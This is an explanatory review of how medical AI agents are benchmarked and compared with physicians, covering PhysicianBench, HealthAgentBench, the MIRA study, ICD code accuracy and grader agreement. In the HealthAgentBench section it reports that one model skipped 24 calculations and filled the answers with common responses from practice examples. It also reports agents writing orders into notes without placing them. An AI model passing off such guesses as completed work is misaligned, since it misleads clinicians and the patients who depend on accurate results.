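These shares are weak evidence for that conclusion. By *InclusionMed*'s count, 356 of the 670 checkpoints (53%) test clinical reasoning, so an agent that failed every type of checkpoint at the same rate would also have about half its failures there. Failure rates are a better guide, and they were highest for placing orders. Among the ten models in November, the median model failed 17% of order checkpoints, 15% of documentation checkpoints, 13% of reasoning checkpoints and 5% of retrieval checkpoints.

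Most of the reasoning failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were omissions. The agent reached broadly the right answer but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare, so the adrenal case is not typical. The pass rate doesn't show what the agent left out, which determines how much the omission matters to the patient.

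The most common failure with orders was describing the right order in the note but never placing it. A doctor who read the note might assume the order had been placed. The wording of the tasks may be part of the problem. In the adrenal task, the agent has to write a plan that covers referrals and save it to a file, so it could conclude that writing the referral down is enough. However, the general instructions for all tasks do tell agents to use the tools to place orders.

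Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 to thoroughness rather than greater medical knowledge. GPT-5.5 covered more of the required points and stuck more closely to the record. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 also made more tool calls, 42 per task compared with 25. But more tool calls aren't enough by themselves, since Kimi-K2.6 also made 42 per task and completed only 17% of tasks.

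Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44% of the tasks that involved interpreting results but 21% of those that involved planning treatment. GPT-5.5 had a smaller gap, completing 46% and 41% respectively. *InclusionMed* also reports that eight of the ten models it tested did worse on treatment than on diagnosis, but its percentages imply that it classed only seven tasks as diagnosis, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

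### HealthAgentBench: images, audits and predictions

PhysicianBench gives agents written reports of scans but not the scans themselves, and each task concerns a single patient. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on medical images and large databases instead. It had 54 tasks in mid-2026, according to *PatientAgentBench* (2026), and has since grown to 75. Fifty use images, 20 use tables from health records and five use data on cancer patients. None of the tasks requires the agent to place an order.

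The agent works in a terminal, where it can write and run its own programs, and it has no access to the web. In the latest results, from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks in one attempt each. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both completed 50.7%. The averages hide large differences between kinds of task:

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
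| Calculate answers from records | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Every answer is correct |
| Find errors planted in records | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | The agent finds every required error |
| Predict new diagnoses | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Predictions at least match a standard statistical model's |
| Correct a chest X-ray report | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No significant errors remain |
| Identify abnormalities on a chest CT | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Every finding is correct |
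| Answer questions about a knee MRI | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | All six answers are correct |

The success criteria differ so much between tasks that these results don't show which work is hardest. In the prediction tasks, an agent only has to match another model, which may often be wrong. In the error-finding tasks, an agent could pass even if nine of every ten rows it flags contain no error. The CT and MRI tasks allow no mistakes.

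Because grading is all-or-nothing, an agent can answer nearly every question in the calculation tasks correctly and still fail most of the tasks. Five of the six tasks divide a set of 51 questions among them, and the sixth contains the whole set. GPT-6 Astra answered 47 questions correctly across the first five tasks and 50 in the sixth, but completed only two of the six tasks.

Claude Opus 5 answered 48 questions correctly in the separate tasks but only 27 in the combined task, where it received them all at once. It had skipped 24 calculations and filled in those answers with the most common responses from its practice examples, a failure that could be hard to notice in a hospital. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the calculations among four other agents and answered all 51 questions correctly.

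## How do agents compare with physicians on the same cases?

A PhysicianBench score shows how many consultations an agent completes, but not how many a physician would complete under the same rules. Two studies of emergency patients in MIMIC-IV tested both physicians and AI. In the 2024 study, the physicians diagnosed far more patients correctly than the models did, but in the 2026 study, an agent called MIRA did better than the physicians. Better models explain much of the reversal, but the physicians' task was also harder in the second study.

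### The 2024 study: Llama 2 against four physicians

For *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had one of four diseases:

- appendicitis (957 patients)
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (648)
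- pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas (538)
- diverticulitis, in which small pouches in the wall of the colon become inflamed (257)

The cases came in two versions. In one, the model received all the relevant findings at once: the patient's account of how the illness developed, the physical examination, laboratory results and radiologists' findings. In the other, it received only the patient's account and had to request the rest. If it requested a test the hospital had never done, the software returned a notice to that effect and prompted it for an alternative.

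The researchers tested five versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They couldn't use GPT-4 because MIMIC's terms barred sending patient data to outside companies. The Llama models could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, so they had to summarize longer cases as they went.

Four physicians diagnosed 80 of the patients, 20 with each of the four diseases. Three were German residents with two to four years of experience, and the fourth was an American hospital physician with 29 years. They received all the findings at once. The researchers mixed in 20 patients with other conditions, such as a hernia, so that the physicians wouldn't notice the same four diseases recurring. The German physicians were right 87.5% of the time on average and the American 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 percentage points below the physicians'.

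The models did even worse when they had to request the findings themselves:

| Model | All findings supplied | Model requests findings |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |

The other two models, which were trained on medical text, produced nonsense when asked to gather information. The physicians never attempted this version, so the study can't show how much accuracy they would have lost.

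Part of the drop came from tests the models didn't request. Doctors diagnose pancreatitis largely from enzyme levels in the blood, but OASST requested those tests in only 56.5% of pancreatitis cases. It correctly diagnosed 44.1% of the pancreatitis patients.

But giving the models more information often made them less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy rose by 21.6 points on pancreatitis when it received only the patient's account and the laboratory results, and by 18.5 points on cholecystitis when it received only the account and the radiologists' findings. Because the information that helped differed between the two, a doctor could use this to improve the model's answers only if they already suspected the right disease. Changing the order of the findings also moved Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by as much as 18 points.

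The models also had trouble with tasks that need almost no medical knowledge. Even with the normal range printed beside each result, Llama 2 Chat recognized only 26.5% of low results as low, and the best model recognized 70.2%. Hager and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

Long records can still distract newer models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on RealICU showed.

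### How MIRA works

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called MIRA on a longer task. The agent starts with only a simulated patient's main complaint and has to question the patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs, request any surgery and admit the patient to the hospital. MIRA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and can call a second model, o1-preview, to plan its next steps.

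MIRA has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options in total. Over 80,000 of these are procedure codes, which the agent finds with a search tool. The agent can also choose from 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests, plus scans. It sends its orders through FHIR, and the software allows only valid tests. The Llama 2 models had no such restriction, and once every two to five patients they tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

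A language model plays the patient, using the account of the illness in the discharge summary. It answers only from that text and is supposed to say "I don't know" to anything else. In *Nature*'s published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that this makes the patient a "perfect historian", because a doctor wrote and organized the account afterward. Real patients forget things, ramble and contradict themselves.

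A physician checked all 933 conversations in the study and found that the simulated patient had never given away the diagnosis. When the researchers reworded questions, its answers stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. These checks show that the simulated patient sticks to its text, but they don't show that real patients talk that way.

The researchers also tested MIRA with six variations of the patient. In five of them, the patient was anxious, convinced of being healthy, convinced of having cancer, able to speak only German, or able to speak only French. The sixth concerned the patient's sex. MIRA's accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 10 points, with the largest fall in the variation on sex. Ferber and colleagues describe its performance as stable because none of the falls was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But each comparison used only 80 patients, so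 it could easily have missed a real drop of several points.

The researchers selected the benchmark's 574 cases by final diagnosis. The cases cover the four abdominal diseases from the 2024 study plus pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and pancreatic cancer. For the 23 patients with pancreatic cancer, MIRA could also look up earlier results, which sometimes included a biopsy that had already confirmed the cancer.

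### Who made more correct diagnoses?

MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 patients correctly. It missed only 2 of the 148 appendicitis cases and was right on 92.3% of the pancreatitis cases. It did worse on urinary tract infections (77.6%) and pneumonia (72.4%).

Two groups of physicians then worked through 311 of the same cases. One group had four board-certified physicians from a university hospital in Germany, each with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other had four residents, one of whom had just qualified, along with a radiologist and a cancer specialist. Each group divided the cases among its members, so each board-certified physician saw about 78 patients. Both groups questioned the same simulated patient as MIRA and had the same tools, but used them through a graphical interface.

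On these cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, the board-certified physicians 78.1% and the mixed group 71.1%. The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) counts the cases in which only one side was right:

| Disease | Cases | Only MIRA right | Only board-certified physician right | Only MIRA right | Only mixed-group physician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
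| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 | 64 | 14 |

The third and fourth columns compare MIRA with the board-certified physicians, and the last two compare it with the mixed group.

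MIRA and the board-certified physicians were both right in 225 cases and both wrong in 20. In the other 66, MIRA was right 48 times and the physician 18 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand studies. But this calculation treats the 311 cases as independent, and only four physicians handled them, so one who struggled with the software could have affected a quarter of the results.

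The results for single diseases are much less certain. Ferber and colleagues highlight pancreatitis, on which MIRA scored 95.2% and the board-certified physicians 78.6%. The gap calculated from the counts for pneumonia is slightly larger, at 19 points, but it is based on only 26 patients. After correction for testing eight diseases, MIRA had no statistically significant lead over the board-certified group on any disease, and its only significant lead over the mixed group was on pancreatitis.

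In 291 of the 311 cases (94%), either MIRA or the board-certified physician was right. An agent could therefore be useful as a second opinion, even to a more accurate physician, though the physician would still have to recognize which diagnosis was correct.

### Which tests did they order?

MIRA requested the physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the board-certified physicians and 88.4% for the mixed group. It also requested 51.1% of the about 36 blood values that the hospital had measured per patient on the first day, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians and 34.6% for the mixed group.

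A referee argued in the *Peer Review File* that an agent which gets better results by ordering more tests "is not necessarily intelligent", just expensive. The researchers replied that MIRA ordered only about half the tests the hospital had ordered, and that the extra tests were cheap blood tests. MIRA requested about 55% of the scans in the record, compared with about 62% for the two groups of physicians. The board-certified physicians also ordered more scans that the hospital hadn't done. For future versions, the researchers suggest adding a second agent that tracks costs, like the one in Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system tested on written cases rather than raw records.

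To combine missed and extra tests in one figure, Ferber and colleagues use the Tversky distance, which is 0 if the orders match the hospital's exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common. They count each extra test twice as heavily as a missed one:

distance = 1 − shared / (shared + 2 × extra + missed)

If the hospital measured 36 blood values and an agent requests 18 of them plus 5 others, the distance is 1 − 18 / (18 + 10 + 18) = 0.61, which is about MIRA's average. A physician who requests 10 of the 36 plus 3 others gets 1 − 10 / (10 + 6 + 26) = 0.76, close to the average of 0.78 for board-certified physicians.

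MIRA's orders therefore resembled the hospital's more closely, but they weren't necessarily better. According to Kather's supplement, some of the recorded values come from routine panels and may not have mattered for the patient. A physician who skipped those values would score worse, even if skipping them was good judgment.

The interface probably explains part of the difference. In most hospitals, a doctor can order a standard panel of blood tests with one click. The researchers left panels out to make the task harder for the agent, so the physicians had to find and tick each test in a list of 246. MIRA could name 25 tests in one request. A busy physician has good reason to stop after ten, and a missing test could lead to a missed diagnosis.

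### Did MIRA choose better treatment?

MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures that the hospital had performed, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. Most of the recorded procedures belong to four diseases:

| Disease | Procedures in the record | Requested by MIRA | Requested by board-certified physicians | Requested by mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 37 | 37 | 27 | 29 |
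| Cholecystitis | 49 | 39 | 29 | 24 |
| Pancreatitis | 55 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 73 | 21 | 11 | 7 |

MIRA got these results while requesting procedures selectively. In cholecystitis, 93% of its requests matched the record, compared with 65% of the board-certified physicians' requests. For most other diseases, MIRA and the physicians were about equally precise.

The table mostly shows who placed an order, which may differ from who knew what the patient needed. Physicians know that surgeons usually remove an inflamed appendix. Some of the ten missing surgery requests may be due to missed diagnoses, but others may be missing because the physician left the decision to the surgeon, as often happens in a real emergency department. The low figures for pancreatic cancer are also hard to interpret because some procedures depended on findings that came after the first day.

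The researchers compared drug orders with current treatment guidelines rather than with the hospital's choices, some of which dated from 2008. An LLM judge decided whether each patient's orders followed the guideline on a treatment such as antibiotics, painkillers or intravenous fluids. A physician checked 256 of these decisions and agreed with 94.5% of them. The comparison covered only patients whom both MIRA and the physician had diagnosed correctly, and left out pancreatic cancer. MIRA's adherence was 35 points higher than the board-certified physicians' and 36 points higher than the mixed group's.

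These large differences may not reflect better judgment. MIRA recorded 95% of the drugs that patients already took at home, while the board-certified physicians recorded 12.5%, even when "continue home medications" counted as a complete list. The first version of the paper presented a similar gap as evidence of MIRA's superior performance. A referee replied that it measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence", since MIRA had been instructed to list every drug. The paper now attributes the gap to how emergency physicians divide their time and work, and no longer treats it as evidence that MIRA is the better clinician.

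The same explanation could apply to painkillers and fluids. A physician in a simulation may enter the diagnosis and main treatment but leave out routine orders that a colleague or nurse would normally handle. The real patients' treatment supports this. When a referee asked how well the Boston hospital's own treatment followed the guidelines, the researchers found lower adherence for antibiotics but high adherence for fluids and painkillers, so the patients' own doctors usually did order them. MIRA's lead in these categories is good evidence that an agent can complete a standard set of orders, which would be useful, but weak evidence that it chooses treatment better than a physician.

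Guideline adherence also doesn't show how dangerous the errors were, which a physician reviewed separately for 56 patients.

Ferber and colleagues also tested whether MIRA could decide which patients to admit, but they didn't compare it with physicians on this decision. Everyone in the main benchmark had been admitted, so the researchers wrote 80 new cases based on MIMIC patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 embolism patients who could have gone home. Missing a patient who needs admission is usually the worse error, but unnecessary admissions use up beds and expose patients to hospital infections.

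### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

The first version of the paper compared MIRA only with the mixed group of physicians. Referees objected that the group's residents, radiologist and cancer specialist were a poor match for the doctors who usually treat such patients, and asked for board-certified emergency physicians. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that Germany has no such certification and that residents provide most emergency care there. They then added the board-certified group, which cut MIRA's lead from 17 points to 10. The lead depends heavily on who the physicians are, so emergency specialists might reduce it further. The study supports the claim that MIRA beat these ten physicians in this simulation, but not that it would beat physicians in general.

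Another referee wrote that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The researchers answered that MIRA and the physicians had the same tools, and that they had modeled the interface on commercial hospital systems. They added that MIRA was limited to 20 turns of conversation, while the physicians had no limit. But the same tools can take more effort for one side to use, as the blood tests show. A referee suggested asking the physicians how realistic the simulation was. The researchers declined because the physicians might no longer remember it accurately, and argued that the simulation's realism was supported by the fact that the physicians had completed the cases. That argument is weak because people can also complete tasks in awkward software.

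Anyone who works like a doctor in Boston scores higher on tests and procedures, so a German physician who prefers ultrasound to a CT scan can lose points for a reasonable choice. That preference can also affect the diagnosis, because the software returns "N/A" for any test the hospital didn't do. Someone whose habits match the hospital's therefore gets more results to work with. The researchers defend "N/A" as safer than having a model invent results, and compare it to a broken machine in a real hospital. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who orders the same tests as the Boston doctors still has an advantage.

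MIRA may have had this advantage. Hager and colleagues noted that over 98% of Llama 2's training text was in English and that it mentioned Americans far more often than any other nationality. GPT-4o probably learned from similar text, and Ferber and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included MIMIC itself.

Every patient in the benchmark had one of eight diseases. Neither MIRA nor the physicians received a list of possible diagnoses, but a physician with 78 patients could have noticed the same few diseases recurring, while MIRA began each case afresh. The small number of diseases may therefore have helped the physicians. The bigger problem is that the benchmark has no patients whose pain turned out to be harmless. An agent that diagnosed appendicitis too readily would do well on the appendicitis cases, and its performance on patients with harmless pain would go untested. Emergency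 doctors see many such patients and have to avoid sending them to surgery.

The comparison is strongest for diagnosis, because agents and physicians assessed the same patients and appendicitis is the same disease in Germany and the United States. The results for tests and treatment depend much more on the software and local habits. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, sees many reasons to consider the findings preliminary and unrepresentative of real medicine. The researchers expect hospitals to start with narrower tasks, such as drafting medication lists, and to have a physician approve each order.

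### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

| | Hager and colleagues | Ferber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Versions of Llama 2 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning |
| Cases | 2,400 patients, four diseases | 574 patients, eight diseases |
| What the model starts with | The patient's account of the illness | The main complaint |
| How it requests tests | In free text, which software interprets | From lists of valid options |
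| What the physicians did | Diagnosed from all the findings | Gathered findings, diagnosed and treated |
| Best accuracy when AI gathers findings | 54.9% | 88.9% |
| Physicians' accuracy | 87.5% to 92.5% | 71.1% and 78.1% |

AI also improved within single diseases, so easier diseases can't explain the improvement. MIRA diagnosed 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 92.3% of pancreatitis cases, compared with 82.0% and 44.1% for OASST. Both sets of patients came from the same hospital, and Ferber and colleagues adapted their data preparation from the earlier study. They removed 26 of 600 candidate cases that lacked essential evidence, such as a chest scan for suspected pneumonia, but even if MIRA had failed all 26, its accuracy would have been 85%.

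The model is probably the main reason for the improvement. GPT-4o can process much longer texts than Llama 2 and follows instructions more reliably. It was available before the 2024 study appeared, but that study used weaker models, partly because of MIMIC's privacy terms. The reversal therefore doesn't measure two years of progress in AI. By 2026, GPT-4o was far behind the leading models on PhysicianBench, and a newer model might do better than MIRA did.

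The tools changed along with the language model. MIRA had a planning model, could not request a nonexistent test, and chose from lists that showed what was available. The two studies can't show how much of the gain came from these aids and how much from GPT-4o. Running GPT-4o in the 2024 software, or Llama 2 with MIRA's tools, would help to separate the two effects.

The reversal also reflects lower scores by the physicians. They averaged 89% in the 2024 study, where they were given all the findings, and the board-certified group scored 78% in the 2026 MIRA study, where they had to gather the findings themselves. Pneumonia and urinary tract infections were hard for everyone and account for some of the difference, but the physicians also did worse on appendicitis. Three of the four physicians in the 2024 study diagnosed all 20 appendicitis patients correctly, while the board-certified physicians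 in the MIRA study missed at least 5 of 43.

The comparison is rough because the physicians and patients were different, but it suggests that physicians also lose accuracy when they have to request every finding, at least in unfamiliar software. Researchers could test this by giving another group of physicians the complete findings for the 311 cases. If this group were as accurate as MIRA, MIRA's lead would come mainly from gathering information, or from the effort the software required of physicians, rather than from better medical reasoning.

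## How do benchmarks decide that an answer is correct?

Matching the hospital's orders more closely didn't make MIRA's orders better. The same doubt applies to every score, because a benchmark can only compare an answer with whatever reference its developers chose. For the 71-year-old woman with a potassium level of 6.2, they could choose among four:

- the ICD code from her stay, which a coder assigned after she went home
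- the orders her team placed, such as stopping her lisinopril
- criteria written by physicians, who might require the agent to stop both lisinopril and spironolactone and repeat the blood test
- a published guideline on treating high potassium

The physicians' criteria and the recorded orders can conflict. If the patient's team stopped only lisinopril, an agent that stopped both drugs would meet the physicians' criteria, but half of its answer would count as wrong when compared with the recorded orders.

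### How accurate are ICD codes?

Diagnosis codes in a patient's record can be wrong or missing. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (Kang, Tseng and Wei, 2026) compared codes for 23 chronic conditions with patients' charts at the University of California, Los Angeles. On average, the chart confirmed the condition in 90% of patients who had at least one code for it. The figure was 100% for blood cancers and 63% for hyperthyroidism, but each of these percentages is based on only about 20 charts.

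Some of the errors come from the way doctors place orders. Many record systems require a diagnosis with every order, and ICD has no code for a disease that is still under investigation. A doctor who orders a bone scan to check for osteoporosis may therefore enter osteoporosis as the diagnosis. In other charts, a positive amphetamine test led to a code for a substance use disorder, although the patient was taking a prescribed drug for attention deficit disorder.

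Kang and colleagues counted codes from several years of visits of all kinds, which gives a disease more chances to be recorded than a single hospital stay does. In *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, which covers 4.7 million discharges, the code for type 2 diabetes was right 94.2% of the time. But about 226,000 admissions of people with diabetes lacked the code, so it captured only about 79% of cases.

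Missing codes lower an agent's score even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent recognized diabetes perfectly in every one of these admissions. It would find 94.2% of the coded cases, since the rest don't have diabetes, and only 79.3% of the cases it named would have a code:

F1 = (2 × 0.793 × 0.942) / (0.793 + 0.942) = 0.86

The best possible doctor would get the same 0.86, while an agent that had learned the coders' habits could score higher.

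Codes for acute illness can be much less complete. *Accuracy of ICD Influenza Discharge Diagnosis Codes in Hospitalized Adults* reports that 61% of 2,257 patients in Valencia with laboratory-confirmed influenza had no influenza code. The tests were part of a surveillance program, so some treating teams may not have known the result. Accuracy also varies by diagnosis within the same patients. In *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, reviewers confirmed 97% of pneumonia codes but only 33% of heart attack codes, although they counted only definite cases related to COVID-19.

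Even experts reading the same record often choose different codes. In *RuCCoD* (2025), a set of Russian records, medical professionals agreed on only 50% of the codes they assigned.

Billing influences which of a patient's true diagnoses becomes the reference answer. Many payers base payment for a hospital stay partly on the codes recorded for it, so hospitals have more reason to record a complication that raises the payment than one that doesn't. Coding rules also determine which diagnosis is listed first. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose CT scan showed a collection of blood the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The paper's agent, Decision2Care, answered that the patient had bleeding in the abdomen. This counted as wrong because the main recorded diagnosis was the inflamed gallbladder that had led to the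 operation.

MIMIC's coders read the full chart, but the public version leaves out many of the notes. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that many codes therefore have no supporting evidence in the text researchers can see. ClinEnv reduces this problem by keeping only codes with evidence in the timeline.

Developers can also introduce errors when they turn codes into labels. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, traced the labels of a published MIMIC-IV dataset back to their codes. Only 11.1% of the patients labeled with tuberculosis had a code for the disease itself. The others had codes such as those for a positive skin test or a past infection, which the developers' keyword search also matched. Only 14.4% of those labeled with lung cancer had a cancer that started in the lung, because the search accepted a malignant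 tumor anywhere in the body.

Partial credit can also hide serious errors. ClinEnv scores a diagnosis code by how many levels of the ICD tree it shares with the correct code. The woman's code, E87.5, means too much potassium, and the next code, E87.6, means too little. Treating her for low potassium could kill her, because the treatment is more potassium. Yet an agent that answered E87.6 would score 0.75, because the two codes share a chapter, block and category, which are three of the four levels. Under AgentEHR's broader categories, the same answer would get full credit.

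### Do recorded orders show the right treatment?

Concordance, or agreement with what the treating team did, is a natural measure for benchmarks built from hospital records because every stay comes with a list of orders, so nobody has to write an answer key. But a team's choice also reflects what the pharmacy stocks, what the senior doctor prefers and what the patient agreed to. If two drugs work equally well and the hospital always uses one of them, an agent that chooses the other will lose points each time. If the team made a mistake, an agent has to make the same mistake to get full marks.

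Bao and colleagues had an LLM judge compare drug decisions in 355 MIMIC-IV admissions with guidelines, which gives a rough estimate of how often recorded care departs from them. The hospital's documented first-day care followed the guidelines in 81.4% of decisions, averaged over patients, and in 66.0% for antibiotics in appendicitis. An agent that followed the guideline on those antibiotics would therefore have disagreed with the record about a third of the time. Some departures may have had good reasons, and some drugs may be missing from the first-day records, so the departure rate doesn't measure how often the doctors were wrong.

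Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ClinEnv measures concordance, so it may count a reasonable alternative as a miss. They argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same cases. That would be true if every model lost about the same number of points for sound alternatives, but some may lose fewer because their decisions are closer to the hospital's usual practice.

Suppose agent A treats 90% of patients properly and tends to choose the hospital's usual drug, while agent B treats 95% properly and tends to choose a different drug that is equally good. A benchmark that counts only exact matches with the hospital's prescriptions would give A about 0.90 and B close to 0, even though B treats more patients properly.

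A comparison by Bao and colleagues shows that this can happen with real orders. They measured how well the drug classes ordered by Decision2Care and by three versions of another agent, MIRA-v2, matched the hospital's. Decision2Care had an F1 of 0.403, and the best MIRA-v2 version had 0.402. They then counted heparin and enoxaparin as one class when doctors gave them to prevent blood clots. Decision2Care's score rose to 0.507, while the best MIRA-v2 score was 0.403.

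Decision2Care went from a tie to a 10-point lead on the same patients and orders, so it must often have chosen one of the two drugs where the hospital used the other. The larger lead doesn't measure skill alone either, because Decision2Care picks from regimens drawn from the Boston hospital's own orders. Training an agent on a hospital's records, as Wu and colleagues did with AgentEHR, could give it a similar advantage.

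Lu and colleagues' reply is therefore more convincing for large gaps between models than for small ones. Local habits are unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's lead of 0.19 over Llama-3.1-8B on ClinEnv's diagnosis stages. But on drugs, the seven models scored between 0.070 and 0.101, and Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than GPT-5.4. The lowest-scoring model could have reached first place by matching the hospital's exact drug in about three more decisions per 100. Developers could test a ranking by scoring the same answers against a second reference, such as orders from doctors at another hospital.

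### How ClinEnv gives partial credit for drugs

ClinEnv's partial credit for similar drugs is meant to be fairer to alternatives. If the agent chose the right action, such as starting a drug, the score depends on how many levels the ATC codes of the two drugs share. Suppose a team started ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, for a patient with pneumonia:

| Agent's answer | ATC code | What it shares with ceftriaxone | Score |
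|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | J01DD04 | Everything | 1.0 |
| Cefotaxime | J01DD01 | Chemical subgroup (J01DD) | 0.8 |
| Cefepime | J01DE01 | Pharmacological class (J01D) | 0.6 |
| Levofloxacin | J01MA12 | Therapeutic group (J01) | 0.3 |

Levofloxacin is an accepted treatment for many pneumonias, but it scores only 0.3 because it is chemically different from ceftriaxone, the drug the team chose. Cefotaxime scores 0.8, even if the patient has an allergy that rules it out. Doctors usually treat an allergy to cefotaxime as an allergy to ceftriaxone too, because the drugs are so similar, so the team's choice may have been a mistake for such a patient. An agent that copied that choice would still score 1.0, while one that noticed the allergy and switched to levofloxacin would score 0.3.

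A similar choice arose in Decision2Care, where a patient with appendicitis had a listed allergy to cefaclor, an antibiotic related to ceftriaxone. The agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then the replacement it tried, cefazolin, so it settled on metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. This was cautious, since many people who are allergic to one drug in this family tolerate another. Under ClinEnv's rule, ciprofloxacin would score 0.3 if the hospital had given ceftriaxone, whatever the patient's allergies.

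The formula works better when chemically similar drugs are interchangeable. Heparin and enoxaparin share a chemical subgroup, so ClinEnv would give a score of 0.8 for prescribing one instead of the other. The same goes for the two iron salts in the case of the anemic woman. But the formula doesn't account for the dose, the patient's kidney function or what the drug is for.

Partial credit also helps to interpret the low drug scores. Lu and colleagues write that models propose "a plausible class of therapy" but rarely the specific drug. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 56% of drug decisions. If the drug in those decisions had always come from the right therapeutic group, as levofloxacin does here, the score would have been at least 0.56 × 0.3 = 0.17. The actual score was 0.097, so many of the drugs must have come from another group. The agent may have shown poor judgment, or it may only have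 been guessing which problem the drug was for.

### Do physicians agree on what a good answer is?

Physicians can write criteria that accept several treatments and reject dangerous ones. The graders for PhysicianBench and for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, use criteria of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

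Someone still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 such decisions. At least two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Agreement on 77.5% of cases is less impressive than it sounds. The physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two of them grading at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

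kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Treating every case as having two graders gives a kappa of about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36.

Little of this disagreement arises because some physicians grade more strictly than others. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in grades and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while most of the rest depends on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding missing information and clarifying ambiguous wording, although these problems explain only about 3% of the variation.

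Physicians agree more when the question is narrower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded short answers to questions from medical students' flashcards. They could see the flashcard's answer, and their average kappa was 0.61. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians decided whether a model had given in to a simulated patient's demands, and their kappa was 0.94. Judging a treatment plan for a patient with several diseases is more like the HealthBench task than like either of these.

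### Can a language model replace the physician grader?

LLM judges are popular because physicians are slow and expensive. In Croxford, Gao and colleagues' *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), an LLM judge graded a summary of a patient's record in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its scores were close to those of seven physicians (intraclass correlation 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge could check the summary against the notes it came from, but grading a treatment decision also requires medical judgment.

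On the German flashcard questions, the best judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a physician agreed with colleagues (kappa 0.694 versus 0.709). It was less like the physicians in how often it declined to grade. Physicians declined more often as the questions got harder, but seven of the nine judge models declined in at most about one case in 200.

Results for broader judgments are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether answers expressed appropriate uncertainty when important facts were missing. On a sample of 50 answers, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. GPT-5.5's grade was more lenient than the human grade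 16 times and stricter once. Adding more judges didn't help because they tended to make the same mistake.

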